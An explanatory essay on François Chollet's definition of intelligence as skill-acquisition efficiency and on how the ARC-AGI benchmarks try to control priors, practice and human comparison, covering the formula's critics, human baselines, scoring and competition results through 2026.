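# Chollet's requirements for a benchmark of general intelligence, and how ARC-AGI tries to meet them

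## What Chollet asks of a benchmark, and why

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with people. Most benchmarks test one kind of performance, such as labelling photographs or playing Go. ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks with the broader aim of measuring how well a test-taker handles unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet, a software engineer best known for the Keras deep-learning library, released the first version in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience (Chollet, 2019). From that definition, Chollet drew a list of requirements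 for any benchmark of human-like general intelligence.

Two more versions have followed, and AI systems have improved on them quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. It reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the leading models scored below 1% on the third version in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the second version. How strong these scores are as evidence of general intelligence depends on how well the tests meet Chollet's requirements.

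### The six requirements

Chollet asked the following of an ideal benchmark:

1. It should state what its scores are supposed to predict outside the test, and show that they do predict it.
2. It should give the same result when different researchers evaluate the same system independently.
3. It should measure broad abilities, on tasks that neither the system nor its developers know in advance, and state how much generalization it demands.
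4. It should control how much experience a system draws on, so that nobody can buy a high score with unlimited training data.
5. It should list, explicitly and in full, the prior knowledge that it assumes.
6. It should be fair to humans and machines alike, assuming only priors that humans have and asking for no more practice than a human could get.

Psychologists who build IQ tests have long required validity (requirement 1) and reliability (requirement 2), though Chollet admitted that he had not yet established validity for his own benchmark. His other requirements are less familiar. Many well-regarded AI benchmarks publish their tasks, let developers train on as much data as they like, and don't state what knowledge they assume. That is fine if the aim is to find out which system labels photographs best. Chollet's case for doing otherwise depends on his claim that intelligence is different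 from skill.

### Why skill alone does not show intelligence

Chollet uses "skill" to mean how well a system performs a single task. In people, great skill at a difficult task is decent evidence of intelligence. People aren't born knowing chess openings and can't play a hundred million games in a lifetime, so a strong player must have learned the game through some more general ability. Chollet argued that this inference fails for machines because their builders can "buy" the same level of skill without the general ability.

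Developers can raise a system's skill at a task with built-in knowledge or with training data. A programmer who understands a game can write that understanding into the program, and the intelligence behind its play is then mostly the programmer's. Chollet's limiting case for training data is a hashtable, a plain lookup table, that stores situations with the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one (its nearest neighbour) and returns that response. With enough stored examples, the table can reach practically any level of skill at its task, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. If the task changes so that the nearest stored case is misleading, the table has no other way to find the right response.

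Chollet thought that some real systems, though more sophisticated than a lookup table, had got their skill in a similar way. His example is OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat the world champions. When OpenAI then let the public play against it, players far below champion level found within days how to beat it reliably.

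This anecdote shows that OpenAI Five's competence was lopsided. The players who beat it needed a few days to find strategies that its 45,000 years of training had not covered, and the system had no comparable way of working out an answer. Someone who looked only at the match against the champions would have missed this. The evidence is limited, though. The winning players had years of Dota experience themselves, so this wasn't a contest between novices and a veteran, and their wins don't show that OpenAI Five couldn't generalize at all.

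Chollet therefore requires a benchmark to control both priors (the task-relevant information a system has before it starts the task) and experience (the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning). If either is unlimited, a high score may reflect only how much knowledge or training the system's builders gave it.

### Local, broad and extreme generalization

When a benchmark limits priors and experience, a system can do well only by generalizing, which means handling situations that differ from those it has encountered. Chollet distinguished degrees of generalization. A program that sorts a list, or that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation, doesn't generalize at all, because it faces no uncertainty.

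Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind, given plenty of earlier ones. An image classifier generalizes locally when it trains on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs, then correctly labels a new one. Most machine learning up to 2019 aimed at this.

A system with broad generalization can handle a category of related tasks, including situations its creators did not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The kettle may be missing or in an odd place, and the robot has to manage without a programmer's help.

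Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks across a wide and open range of domains, when those tasks share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly some other intelligent species.

At any of these degrees, a task may be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared the system for it. Chollet therefore asked for developer-aware generalization, in which neither the system nor its developers have met the situation before. A test whose tasks were known to the developers would partly measure the developers, even if the system had never seen the tasks, which is why requirement 3 mentions developers.

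Other researchers have found Chollet's scale usable. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes a family of small artificial worlds, each governed by a combination of rules. The difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the experimenters hold back from training. On Chollet's scale, the three easiest levels count as local generalization, and the next is only a small step towards broad generalization. This comes close to meeting Chollet's request that benchmark designers state how much generalization they demand. The experimenters can do this because they wrote the rules and can count the ones they held out, whereas a designer who invents each puzzle by hand has no such count.

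### The formula

Chollet turned the argument into a formula. In schematic form:

intelligence = expected value of [ (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience) ]

Skill is the system's level of performance on a task. Generalization difficulty is how far a solution that works at test time must differ from the simplest one that worked in training. It ranges from about 0, where the training solution also works at test time, to 1, where it is no help. Priors and experience have the meanings given above and are measured as shares of the information that a solution requires. The expected value is an average over all tasks in a stated scope and over the different courses of training by which the system might learn each one. The full version also weights tasks by how much the assessor values skill at them.

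Suppose, with invented numbers, that two learners each start with priors of 0.2 and reach skill 1 on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6. One needs experience of 0.2 to get there and the other needs 0.6.

- The quick learner scores (1 × 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5.
- The slow learner scores (1 × 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75.

A conventional benchmark would give both learners the same score. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner is twice as intelligent with respect to this task. The slow learner used three times as much experience, but the ratio is two rather than three because the measure also counts the priors each learner started with against it.

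The lookup table scores low on Chollet's formula because it needs training examples so dense that every test case lies close to one of them. This pushes generalization difficulty, in the numerator, towards zero, and the examples themselves increase the experience term in the denominator. Hand-written expertise also lowers the score, because it counts as priors, which are in the denominator too. These results fit the argument that skill gained through extensive training data or built-in knowledge is not evidence of intelligence, as expected, since the formula was designed to reflect that argument.

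Efficiency here means economical use of information. Chollet left computing time, energy and risk out of the fraction, though he mentioned that a fuller definition might include them. Later writers often use "efficiency" to mean cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, compared cost with performance, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and took this to confirm Chollet's insight. The finding is good evidence that accuracy alone leaves out a great deal, but it doesn't measure any system's priors or experience. A system could be cheap to run precisely because its developers had used enormous amounts of data to build it.

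### A measure that nobody can compute

The schematic formula looks like something one could fill in. The full one is not. Chollet defined its terms with Kolmogorov complexity, written H(s), which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols s. There is also a relative version, H(s | r), the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has r to work from. Generalization difficulty then becomes:

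H(test-time solution | training-time solution) / H(test-time solution)

Both solutions are programs, each the shortest that does its job. If the program that handled the training cases also handles the test, it needs almost no additions and the ratio is near 0. Similarly, the priors term is the fraction of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies. The experience term sums, over all steps, how much each new piece of data shortens the part of the solution the system still lacks.

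However, no algorithm can compute H for arbitrary strings. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, reviews the proof and attempts to get around it, and finds some approximation methods viable but others, including a popular one, problematic. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024) raises this problem directly against Chollet in *On a measure of intelligence*, observing that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H.

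His second complaint is more damaging to this formula. The value of H depends on the programming language. Theorists usually dismiss this because switching between two general-purpose languages changes H by no more than some constant. But a constant that matters little when added to a single large quantity can greatly change a ratio. In Gurevich's example, the numerator of the difficulty fraction is 1 and the denominator is 100, so the difficulty is 0.01, which is very easy. In another language, where every complexity is larger by a million, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 over 1,000,100, or nearly 1, which is about as hard as a task can be. As Gurevich conceded, one can fix a single sensible language, at least in principle, but then the choice of language is part of the measurement and somebody has to defend it.

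Chollet was not the first to face this problem. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure that scores an agent by its performance across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. They also measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and they named its incomputability as the main drawback. Their measure places no limits on the agent's internal workings. This makes it very general, but it also means the measure makes no deduction for knowledge the agent's builders put in, the deduction Chollet cared about most.

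Chollet had already answered this in 2019. He offered the definition as a "North Star", a guide for people who design tests and learning systems, and expected anyone who wanted actual numbers to use a computable approximation. Gurevich came to a similar view. He found the formalization unconvincing and noted that it yields no theorems, but he liked the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency and thought the mathematics could serve as inspiration for it.

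A designer can keep tasks secret, limit training data, write down the assumed priors and test people alongside machines without computing H. Only the requirement to state generalization difficulty depends on the mathematics, and Chollet said that a qualitative description would do as a minimum. The formula can't yet be used to score a particular system, so an ARC-AGI percentage is not a value of it.

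One can also doubt that skill-acquisition efficiency is what people mean by intelligence. When Gurevich raised this with Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six definitions, including learning efficiency, and preferred one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Chen also drew on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a proposed definition of a vague everyday concept should be judged by how satisfactory it is for some purpose, not as right or wrong. By that standard, Chollet's definition does rather well. It may leave out creativity, for instance, which Gurevich reported as a common complaint, but test designers can use it to identify which shortcuts to block, which they can't do with a definition that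 equates intelligence with performance.

### The format of ARC-AGI-1

Chollet tried to meet these requirements with the set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The rule might be to fill each closed outline with yellow, or to continue a pattern behind an obstacle. The test-taker then receives a new input grid and must choose the size of the output grid and draw it from scratch.

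Chollet made 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, and kept 200 of the evaluation tasks private. A task has 3.3 demonstration pairs on average. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker gets three trials at each test input and, after each trial, learns only whether the answer was correct. One wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

Most of ARC-AGI's design choices follow from Chollet's requirements. Three or four demonstrations are too few for a system to solve a task by looking up stored answers, at least within that single task. Every task has its own rule, so memorizing the training tasks doesn't solve the evaluation tasks. The puzzles contain no text and are supposed to require only Core Knowledge, the basic assumptions about objects, agents, number and geometry that humans are born with, according to one theory in developmental psychology.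 Chollet fell short on generalization difficulty. He said he was aiming for broad generalization, but he didn't quantify the tasks' generalization difficulty, and suggested that researchers might later estimate it from how well people do on them.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, Chollet's approach risks tying the concept so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle that the benchmark measures little beyond aptitude for that class. This is a fair objection to ARC-AGI-1, because coloured grids are a narrow sample of the things a person can learn to do, and the requirements on priors and practice don't widen it. Requirement 3 asks for broad abilities, but only the evidence demanded by requirement 1, that scores predict something outside the test, could settle whether the grids measure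 them.

The later versions changed the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules or applies them in sequence. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, compared with about 30 in ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* defines a score based on action efficiency, which is how few moves the player needs compared with a human baseline.

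## Human-like priors and fair comparison with people

Requirements 5 and 6, which call for priors that are stated and human-like, are about fairness. Chollet's case for them has four premises:

1. Every learner needs priors, because data alone don't determine how to generalize.
2. Unstated priors can give humans or machines an advantage that nobody notices.
3. Fully quantifying a system's priors is impractical, so a fair comparison has to be between systems with similar ones.
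4. A test of human-like intelligence should be built on the knowledge humans are born with.

The need for priors follows from the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A learner beats random guessing only when its assumptions suit the problems it faces. The theorem doesn't identify those assumptions, so it supports the first premise but doesn't settle the fourth.

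Chollet gave IQ tests as an example of hidden priors, since they rely on much innate and learned knowledge that their designers never list. A machine that fails a question about a clock face may reason badly, or it may never have learned to read a clock.

The third premise is there for practical reasons. In principle, one could use Chollet's formula to compare systems with very different priors, because it reduces priors to a single number.

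The only human priors Chollet counted were knowledge about the outside world, such as what makes something an object. He set aside reflexes because they matter only for building an artificial body, and inborn learning strategies because he regarded them as part of intelligence itself.

### The conditions for a fair comparison

Besides similar priors, Chollet required a shared scope, meaning that both systems can learn the same tasks, and a fixed threshold of skill that both can reach. One then compares how much experience each needed to reach that threshold. If a person and a program both learn to play a new card game competently, the one that needed fewer hands is more intelligent.

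ARC-AGI-1 reverses this procedure. It gives everyone the same few demonstrations as experience within each task and compares how many tasks each test-taker solves. This is a reasonable substitute as long as most of the test-taker's relevant information comes from the demonstrations.

### Core Knowledge in the puzzles

Chollet took his list of priors from the four systems of Core Knowledge:

- **Objects.** People expect things to hold together, to go on existing when hidden, and to affect each other only by contact. In ARC-AGI-1, touching cells or cells of one colour form an object, noise may cover part of it, and one shape may slide until it meets another.
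- **Agents and goals.** People expect some objects to have intentions and to pursue them efficiently. The puzzles are still images, but one can read some of them as the start and end of a purposeful act, such as a line that turns at obstacles to reach a target. Chollet thought this prior helpful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- **Number.** People can compare, add and subtract small quantities. The puzzles involve counting and sorting, with quantities up to about ten.
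- **Geometry and topology.** People have a sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside. The puzzles use symmetry, rotation, scaling and enclosure.

One of Chollet's examples combines several of these. Each input grid contains a number of small objects, and the right answer is the object that appears most often. The solver has to see groups of cells as objects, recognize that two objects in different places are of the same kind, count each kind, compare the totals, and draw the most common object in the output grid. The solver isn't told that frequency matters. A solver might first guess that the answer is the largest object, and would have to drop that idea on finding a demonstration that contradicts it.

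Chollet excluded anything people have to learn: language, symbols such as arrows, concepts such as "cat" and "dog", and games such as chess that some people have practised. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the designers of the third version kept to this rule and also excluded digits, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". But they allowed gravity and momentum, which are not on Chollet's 2019 list of allowed priors.

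### Is this what humans are born with?

Psychologists haven't settled what is innate. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on an evolutionary program for solving ARC, notes that Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler described four systems of innate knowledge and considered a fifth for social cognition, and that later work has expanded the list to six. Chollet conceded that the question was open and that ARC might not capture human priors correctly, and he wanted the test to change as the science did.

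For a comparison to be fair, the person and the AI system must both have the assumed knowledge when they take the test. It makes little difference whether the person was born with it or learned it by the age of three. Leaving a prior off the list would do more harm to the fairness of the comparison.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. This is some evidence that the tasks don't depend heavily on specialized knowledge. But a survey like this can't detect the effect of knowledge that all the participants share, such as familiarity with diagrams on a screen.

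*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects to the ban on language, arguing that all neurologically normal humans have language, so including it gives models no unfair advantage. It adds that in 1939 David Wechsler, who designed widely used IQ tests, was already calling for both verbal and nonverbal tasks. The objection works against any claim that ARC covers all of human intelligence, but it is weaker against the ban itself. People share the capacity for language but have to learn a particular one, and a language model has read far more text than any person could, so the two would not be equally prepared for a test that uses language.

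### Why use a human scale at all?

Other researchers reject the human starting point. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, argued that a concept of intelligence should not depend on any particular senses, environments or goals. They noted that some IQ tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a computer. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) supports a proposal by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe for a universal test that could assess even extraterrestrial life without a bias towards humans.

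Chollet answered with an analogy to physical fitness. We sensibly call a person who can run, swim and climb generally fit, even though no human body can cope with the surface of Venus. He thought human minds are specialized in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points but bad at finding the longest one. They handle shape puzzles well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

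In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter noted that much of the brain is specialized for processing the senses, and wondered whether humans would score very highly on their measure. Chollet roughly agreed with them that human intelligence is specialized, but disagreed about what a test should do. He argued that any measure needs a stated range of tasks, and that human-relevant tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. He did not deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or have value.

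This answer seems right for a benchmark of *human-like* intelligence, to the extent that somebody has to choose the tasks, and a designer who can't tell whether a task is sensible can't check the test. But it also means that ARC-AGI can't measure how well a machine does on tasks people can't solve.

### What the rule on priors means for language models

Chollet wrote in the 2019 paper that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Read literally, this excludes every large language model, and so conflicts with much of the benchmark's later use. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing before testing, whether that training counts as priors or experience.

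On a milder reading, only task-relevant information counts as a prior, which excludes facts about the kings of France because they don't help with coloured grids. But the training text also includes plenty of geometry and a great deal of computer code that rotates, crops and counts things in arrays, and at least some of this is probably relevant.

The ARC Prize Foundation tests language models anyway. For its official leaderboard, *ARC-AGI-3* requires instead that nobody has prepared the system specially for the benchmark. The paper likens such a system to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. A model can meet this condition and still bring far more relevant knowledge than the person.

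Low scores are therefore easier to interpret than high ones, which made ARC-AGI results clearer while models were failing it. A model's failure on a puzzle that people find easy is more striking if the model has extra priors, but if it succeeds, we can't tell from the score alone how much of the success came from those priors.

### Same puzzles, different rules

A correct answer tells us more if we know how the test-taker reached it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined how test-takers solved puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for an output grid and a written rule for each puzzle, then compared the results with earlier data from people.

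The models first received the grids as arrays of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles on its first try, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. When the models also received pictures, none of them reached 6% at the same settings. Letting o3 run Python code raised its score on pictures to 29.2%.

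In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant described it that way. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and a person looking at coloured squares would have no such order to use.

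Overall, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea or didn't fit the demonstrations, compared with about 7% for people. When o3 worked from images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but drew the right grid for only 29.2%. Accuracy therefore overstated how well o3 grasped the intended rules when it worked from numbers and understated it when it worked from images.

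These percentages are imperfect evidence because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and no one gave people the numerical version, which might have led them to take similar shortcuts. The models tested are also much weaker than today's. Still, the results show a gap in requirement 6. The input format can help one test-taker and hinder another, even when both get the same puzzle and the same priors are listed for both.

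### What "humans solve 100%" means

The ARC Prize Foundation describes ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the people who tried each task succeeded. A typical person scores much lower than 100%.

In 2019, there was little evidence of how well people did on the tasks. Chollet reported that at least one of three high-IQ people, working separately, had solved each task. Two early testers of the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues, but such testers are not typical of the general population.

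LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, recruited 1,729 online workers to attempt ARC-AGI-1's public tasks. Most received five random tasks, with three attempts at each. Among people who took the evaluation tasks, 33.8% solved every one they tried and 16.7% solved none. Most of the pay did not depend on correct answers, and the researchers warned that the averages describe how online workers typically perform at that pay rate and are not a fixed measure of human ability.

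For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person and paid them a fee plus $5 for each correct task. A candidate task advanced only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two attempts. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants for that benchmark, with about ten people trying each environment. Developers reworked any environment that fewer than two people could finish. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* instead gives 458 participants, and its results for the 25 public environments add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays.

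| Test | Typical result | Panel result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, online workers | 76.2% of training tasks, 64.2% of public evaluation tasks | At least one person solved 98.8% of tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2, in person | 66% of attempted test grids | At least two people solved every task |
| ARC-AGI-3, public environments | 42% of plays ended in a full solution | At least two people finished every environment |

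The typical figure may be lower still on the hidden tasks that the foundation uses to score AI. The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* estimates that people averaged 53% or less on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. About 4.8 people solved each task, and the post assumes that nine or ten tried it. Chollet and colleagues report that two to ten people tried each task, so the true average could be higher. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private environments harder than the public ones, so 42% is probably too high for the private ones.

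The panel figure is the right one for part of requirement 6, because an environment that a couple of ordinary people can finish on first contact doesn't depend on knowledge that only machines have. But it is misleading for comparing people with AI, because adding people to a panel makes it more likely that somebody succeeds.

Critics objected to ARC-AGI-3's launch slogan, which put humans at 100% and AI below 1%. momom2, a forum commenter, called it "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure that guaranteed the result. The Decoder's *ARC AGI 3 offers 2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned more mildly that humans and machines were not on the same scale. They were right that the two numbers measure different things, but the gap was real. ARC Prize later replaced its strict baseline, the second-best player, with the median player and loosened the cap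 on level scores. It said the two changes together shifted scores by about half a percentage point.

### Scoring by action efficiency

In ARC-AGI-3's scoring, an action is any move that affects the state of the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The foundation ranks the action counts of the people who completed the level and uses the middle count as the baseline, or the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even. The ratio of the baseline to the AI's action count is squared, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their level number, and an unfinished level scores zero.

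Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An AI takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, then fails the last. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.75 / 15, or about 32%

Matching the baseline on all four completed levels would have earned it 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

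In 2019, Chollet had already listed ARC's all-or-nothing scoring as a weakness. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples, try answers and receive feedback until it could reliably solve any new case. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed, which he considered a more direct measure of intelligence as he defined it.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. Completing a level serves as the fixed skill threshold that Chollet's conditions call for, and the action count is a rough measure of experience, since players have to act to find out anything, including the goal. The measure is rough because one move may reveal a whole rule while the next ten reveal nothing, and because the count also includes moves that a player makes after understanding the game.

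By this measure, AI has overtaken the people tested. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests, used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI. If anything, the comparison understates Astra's lead over a typical participant, since the median includes only people who completed the level.

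Counting actions doesn't measure the thinking between them. A model can reason at any length before a move without lowering its score. People's thinking isn't counted either, but they had a soft limit of 20 minutes per environment. Comparing costs gives a crude idea of the difference. Astra's run at its highest effort setting cost $17,332 for the 55 semi-private environments, or about $315 each, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize estimated that electricity equivalent to the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

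Chollet was measuring how efficiently a system uses information, so the cost of computing isn't a serious objection under his definition. Pretraining is a bigger problem, because the action count starts only at the first move and leaves out what Astra learned beforehand. Human participants also arrive with years of experience, some of it from video games. Astra has met the part of Chollet's comparison that concerns new experience, but nobody has shown that it meets the condition of similar priors, which requires its relevant knowledge to be similar to theirs.

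## Tasks nobody has seen and limits on practice

Machine-learning researchers usually test generalization on examples held back from training. If a developer trains an image classifier on a thousand photographs and tests it on a hundred new ones, the error rate on the new ones is its generalization error. Chollet called this system-centric generalization because it is defined only by what the system has encountered before, regardless of what the developer knew.

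To show what this leaves out, Chollet described an engineer who solves an IQ test item and writes the solution down as a program. The program has no training data, so the item is new to it, and by the ordinary measure it generalizes perfectly. But because the engineer did all the thinking, Chollet considered the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Thomas Evans had done much the same in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests.

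Developer-aware generalization treats the developer as part of the system, so a benchmark has to keep its tasks secret from the developer as well as the AI. It also has to limit practice. Chollet's examples were CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two video-game benchmarks that test AI players on levels they have not seen. Developers have the program that generates the levels, so they can produce as much practice material as they like. Limiting training data doesn't remove the need for secrecy, because a developer who knows the tasks can program the answers into the system. Psychologists assume that people don't practise for intelligence tests, but a benchmark for machines has to prevent practice. Chollet wanted it to be a game that nobody can practise before the test session.

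### How ARC-AGI-1 tries to prevent practice

Besides using a private evaluation set, unique tasks and few demonstrations, Chollet avoided generating ARC-AGI-1's puzzles from a single "master" program, because a developer who worked out that program could solve every puzzle it produced.

Chollet also relied on the tasks being hard to generate artificially, so that nobody could mass-produce similar puzzles and train a system on millions of them. He knew that people might find a way to do this. He also warned that 1,000 tasks with overlapping concepts might be open to shortcuts, and he expected public competitions to expose any shortcut quickly.

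### What the competitions showed

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. The entrant writes a library of simple grid operations, and the computer tries combinations until one turns every demonstration input into its output. This method requires no mass practice but a lot of developer knowledge, because the entrant has to guess which operations the hidden puzzles will need. Most solvers worked this way for the next three years.

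In 2024, test-time training raised the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 53.5%. With this method, a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a test puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. This is close to what Chollet wanted, since the system learns from experience that the test supplies. But the network's starting weights still reflect what its developers trained it on earlier.

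NVIDIA's team, NVARC, won the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2, with a score of 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the cost as $0.20 per task. NVARC combined test-time training with synthetic data (artificially generated training examples) in a model with 4 billion weights. A winning team's use of manufactured practice material counts against Chollet's prediction. But the system failed about three quarters of the tasks, so this material was far from covering everything in the hidden set.

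In 2026, four teams passed 85%, the grand-prize threshold, and Yi-Chia Chen's winning system reached 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) notes that the evaluation ran offline on hidden tasks, which prevented systems from sending the puzzles to a large commercial model over the internet. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not describe the winners' training data, so we can't tell whether the score reflects better learning from three demonstrations or much denser practice beforehand. Researchers can check this directly because the winning solutions are open source.

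### Mass-produced puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation now accepts that dense practice can defeat the first two versions, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do it. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats. ARC puzzles suit this because a program can check an answer grid exactly. The loop can produce millions of puzzles, so a hidden test puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practised. The model then has little left to adapt to, much like Chollet's lookup table with enough stored examples.

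The foundation believes that this has happened with leading reasoning models, whether or not their developers intended it. It cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt gave no colour code and did not mention ARC-AGI.

This shows that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material, but not that it included any private task or that Google trained the model on millions of imitations. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web text. The foundation's broader claim is plausible mainly because the method is so easy to carry out, and the colour code is only slight further evidence for it.

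*ARC-AGI-3* also reports that language models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so exposure to web text is evidently not enough. But reasoning models differ from these models in their training as well as in how long they think, so the comparison can't rule out practice on similar puzzles as the reason they do better.

### What small models can do without pretraining

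Pretraining is a model's initial training on a very large, general body of data. Some researchers avoid it, which makes their results easier to interpret.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch in an hour and a half. It learned from the training puzzles and from the evaluation puzzles with their test answers hidden. ARC Prize gave two of its 2025 paper awards to other small systems, the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC. Faisal reports a larger system from 2026.

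| System | Description | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Trains on a single puzzle, with no outside data | about 20–34% | about 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | Trains on ARC puzzles only | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | About 7 million weights | about 45% | about 8% |
| 2026 model | 76 million weights, trained from scratch | not given | 35.69% |

These scores don't all come from the same set of tasks, so small differences mean little. CompressARC comes closest to Chollet's conditions, since it practices only on the puzzle it is solving. The 76-million-weight model did far better on ARC-AGI-2, but "from scratch" only means that it started with no learned knowledge. Its developers could still have trained it on any number of synthetic puzzles.

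The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that the startup Poetiq scored 75% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a system built on OpenAI's pretrained GPT-5.2. Most small systems score low, which suggests that large-scale prior training helps a great deal, though Poetiq also had an advantage because anyone could see the tasks it was tested on.

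Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic program, with no neural networks, that searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The program avoids the problem of unlimited data, but its pattern detectors encode their developers' knowledge, much like the operations in the 2020 winner's library.

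### Private games unlike the public ones

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private environments, called semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet, and accepts a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other half for the competition. The designers also gave the private games mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones, so a developer can't prepare by generating variations on the public games.

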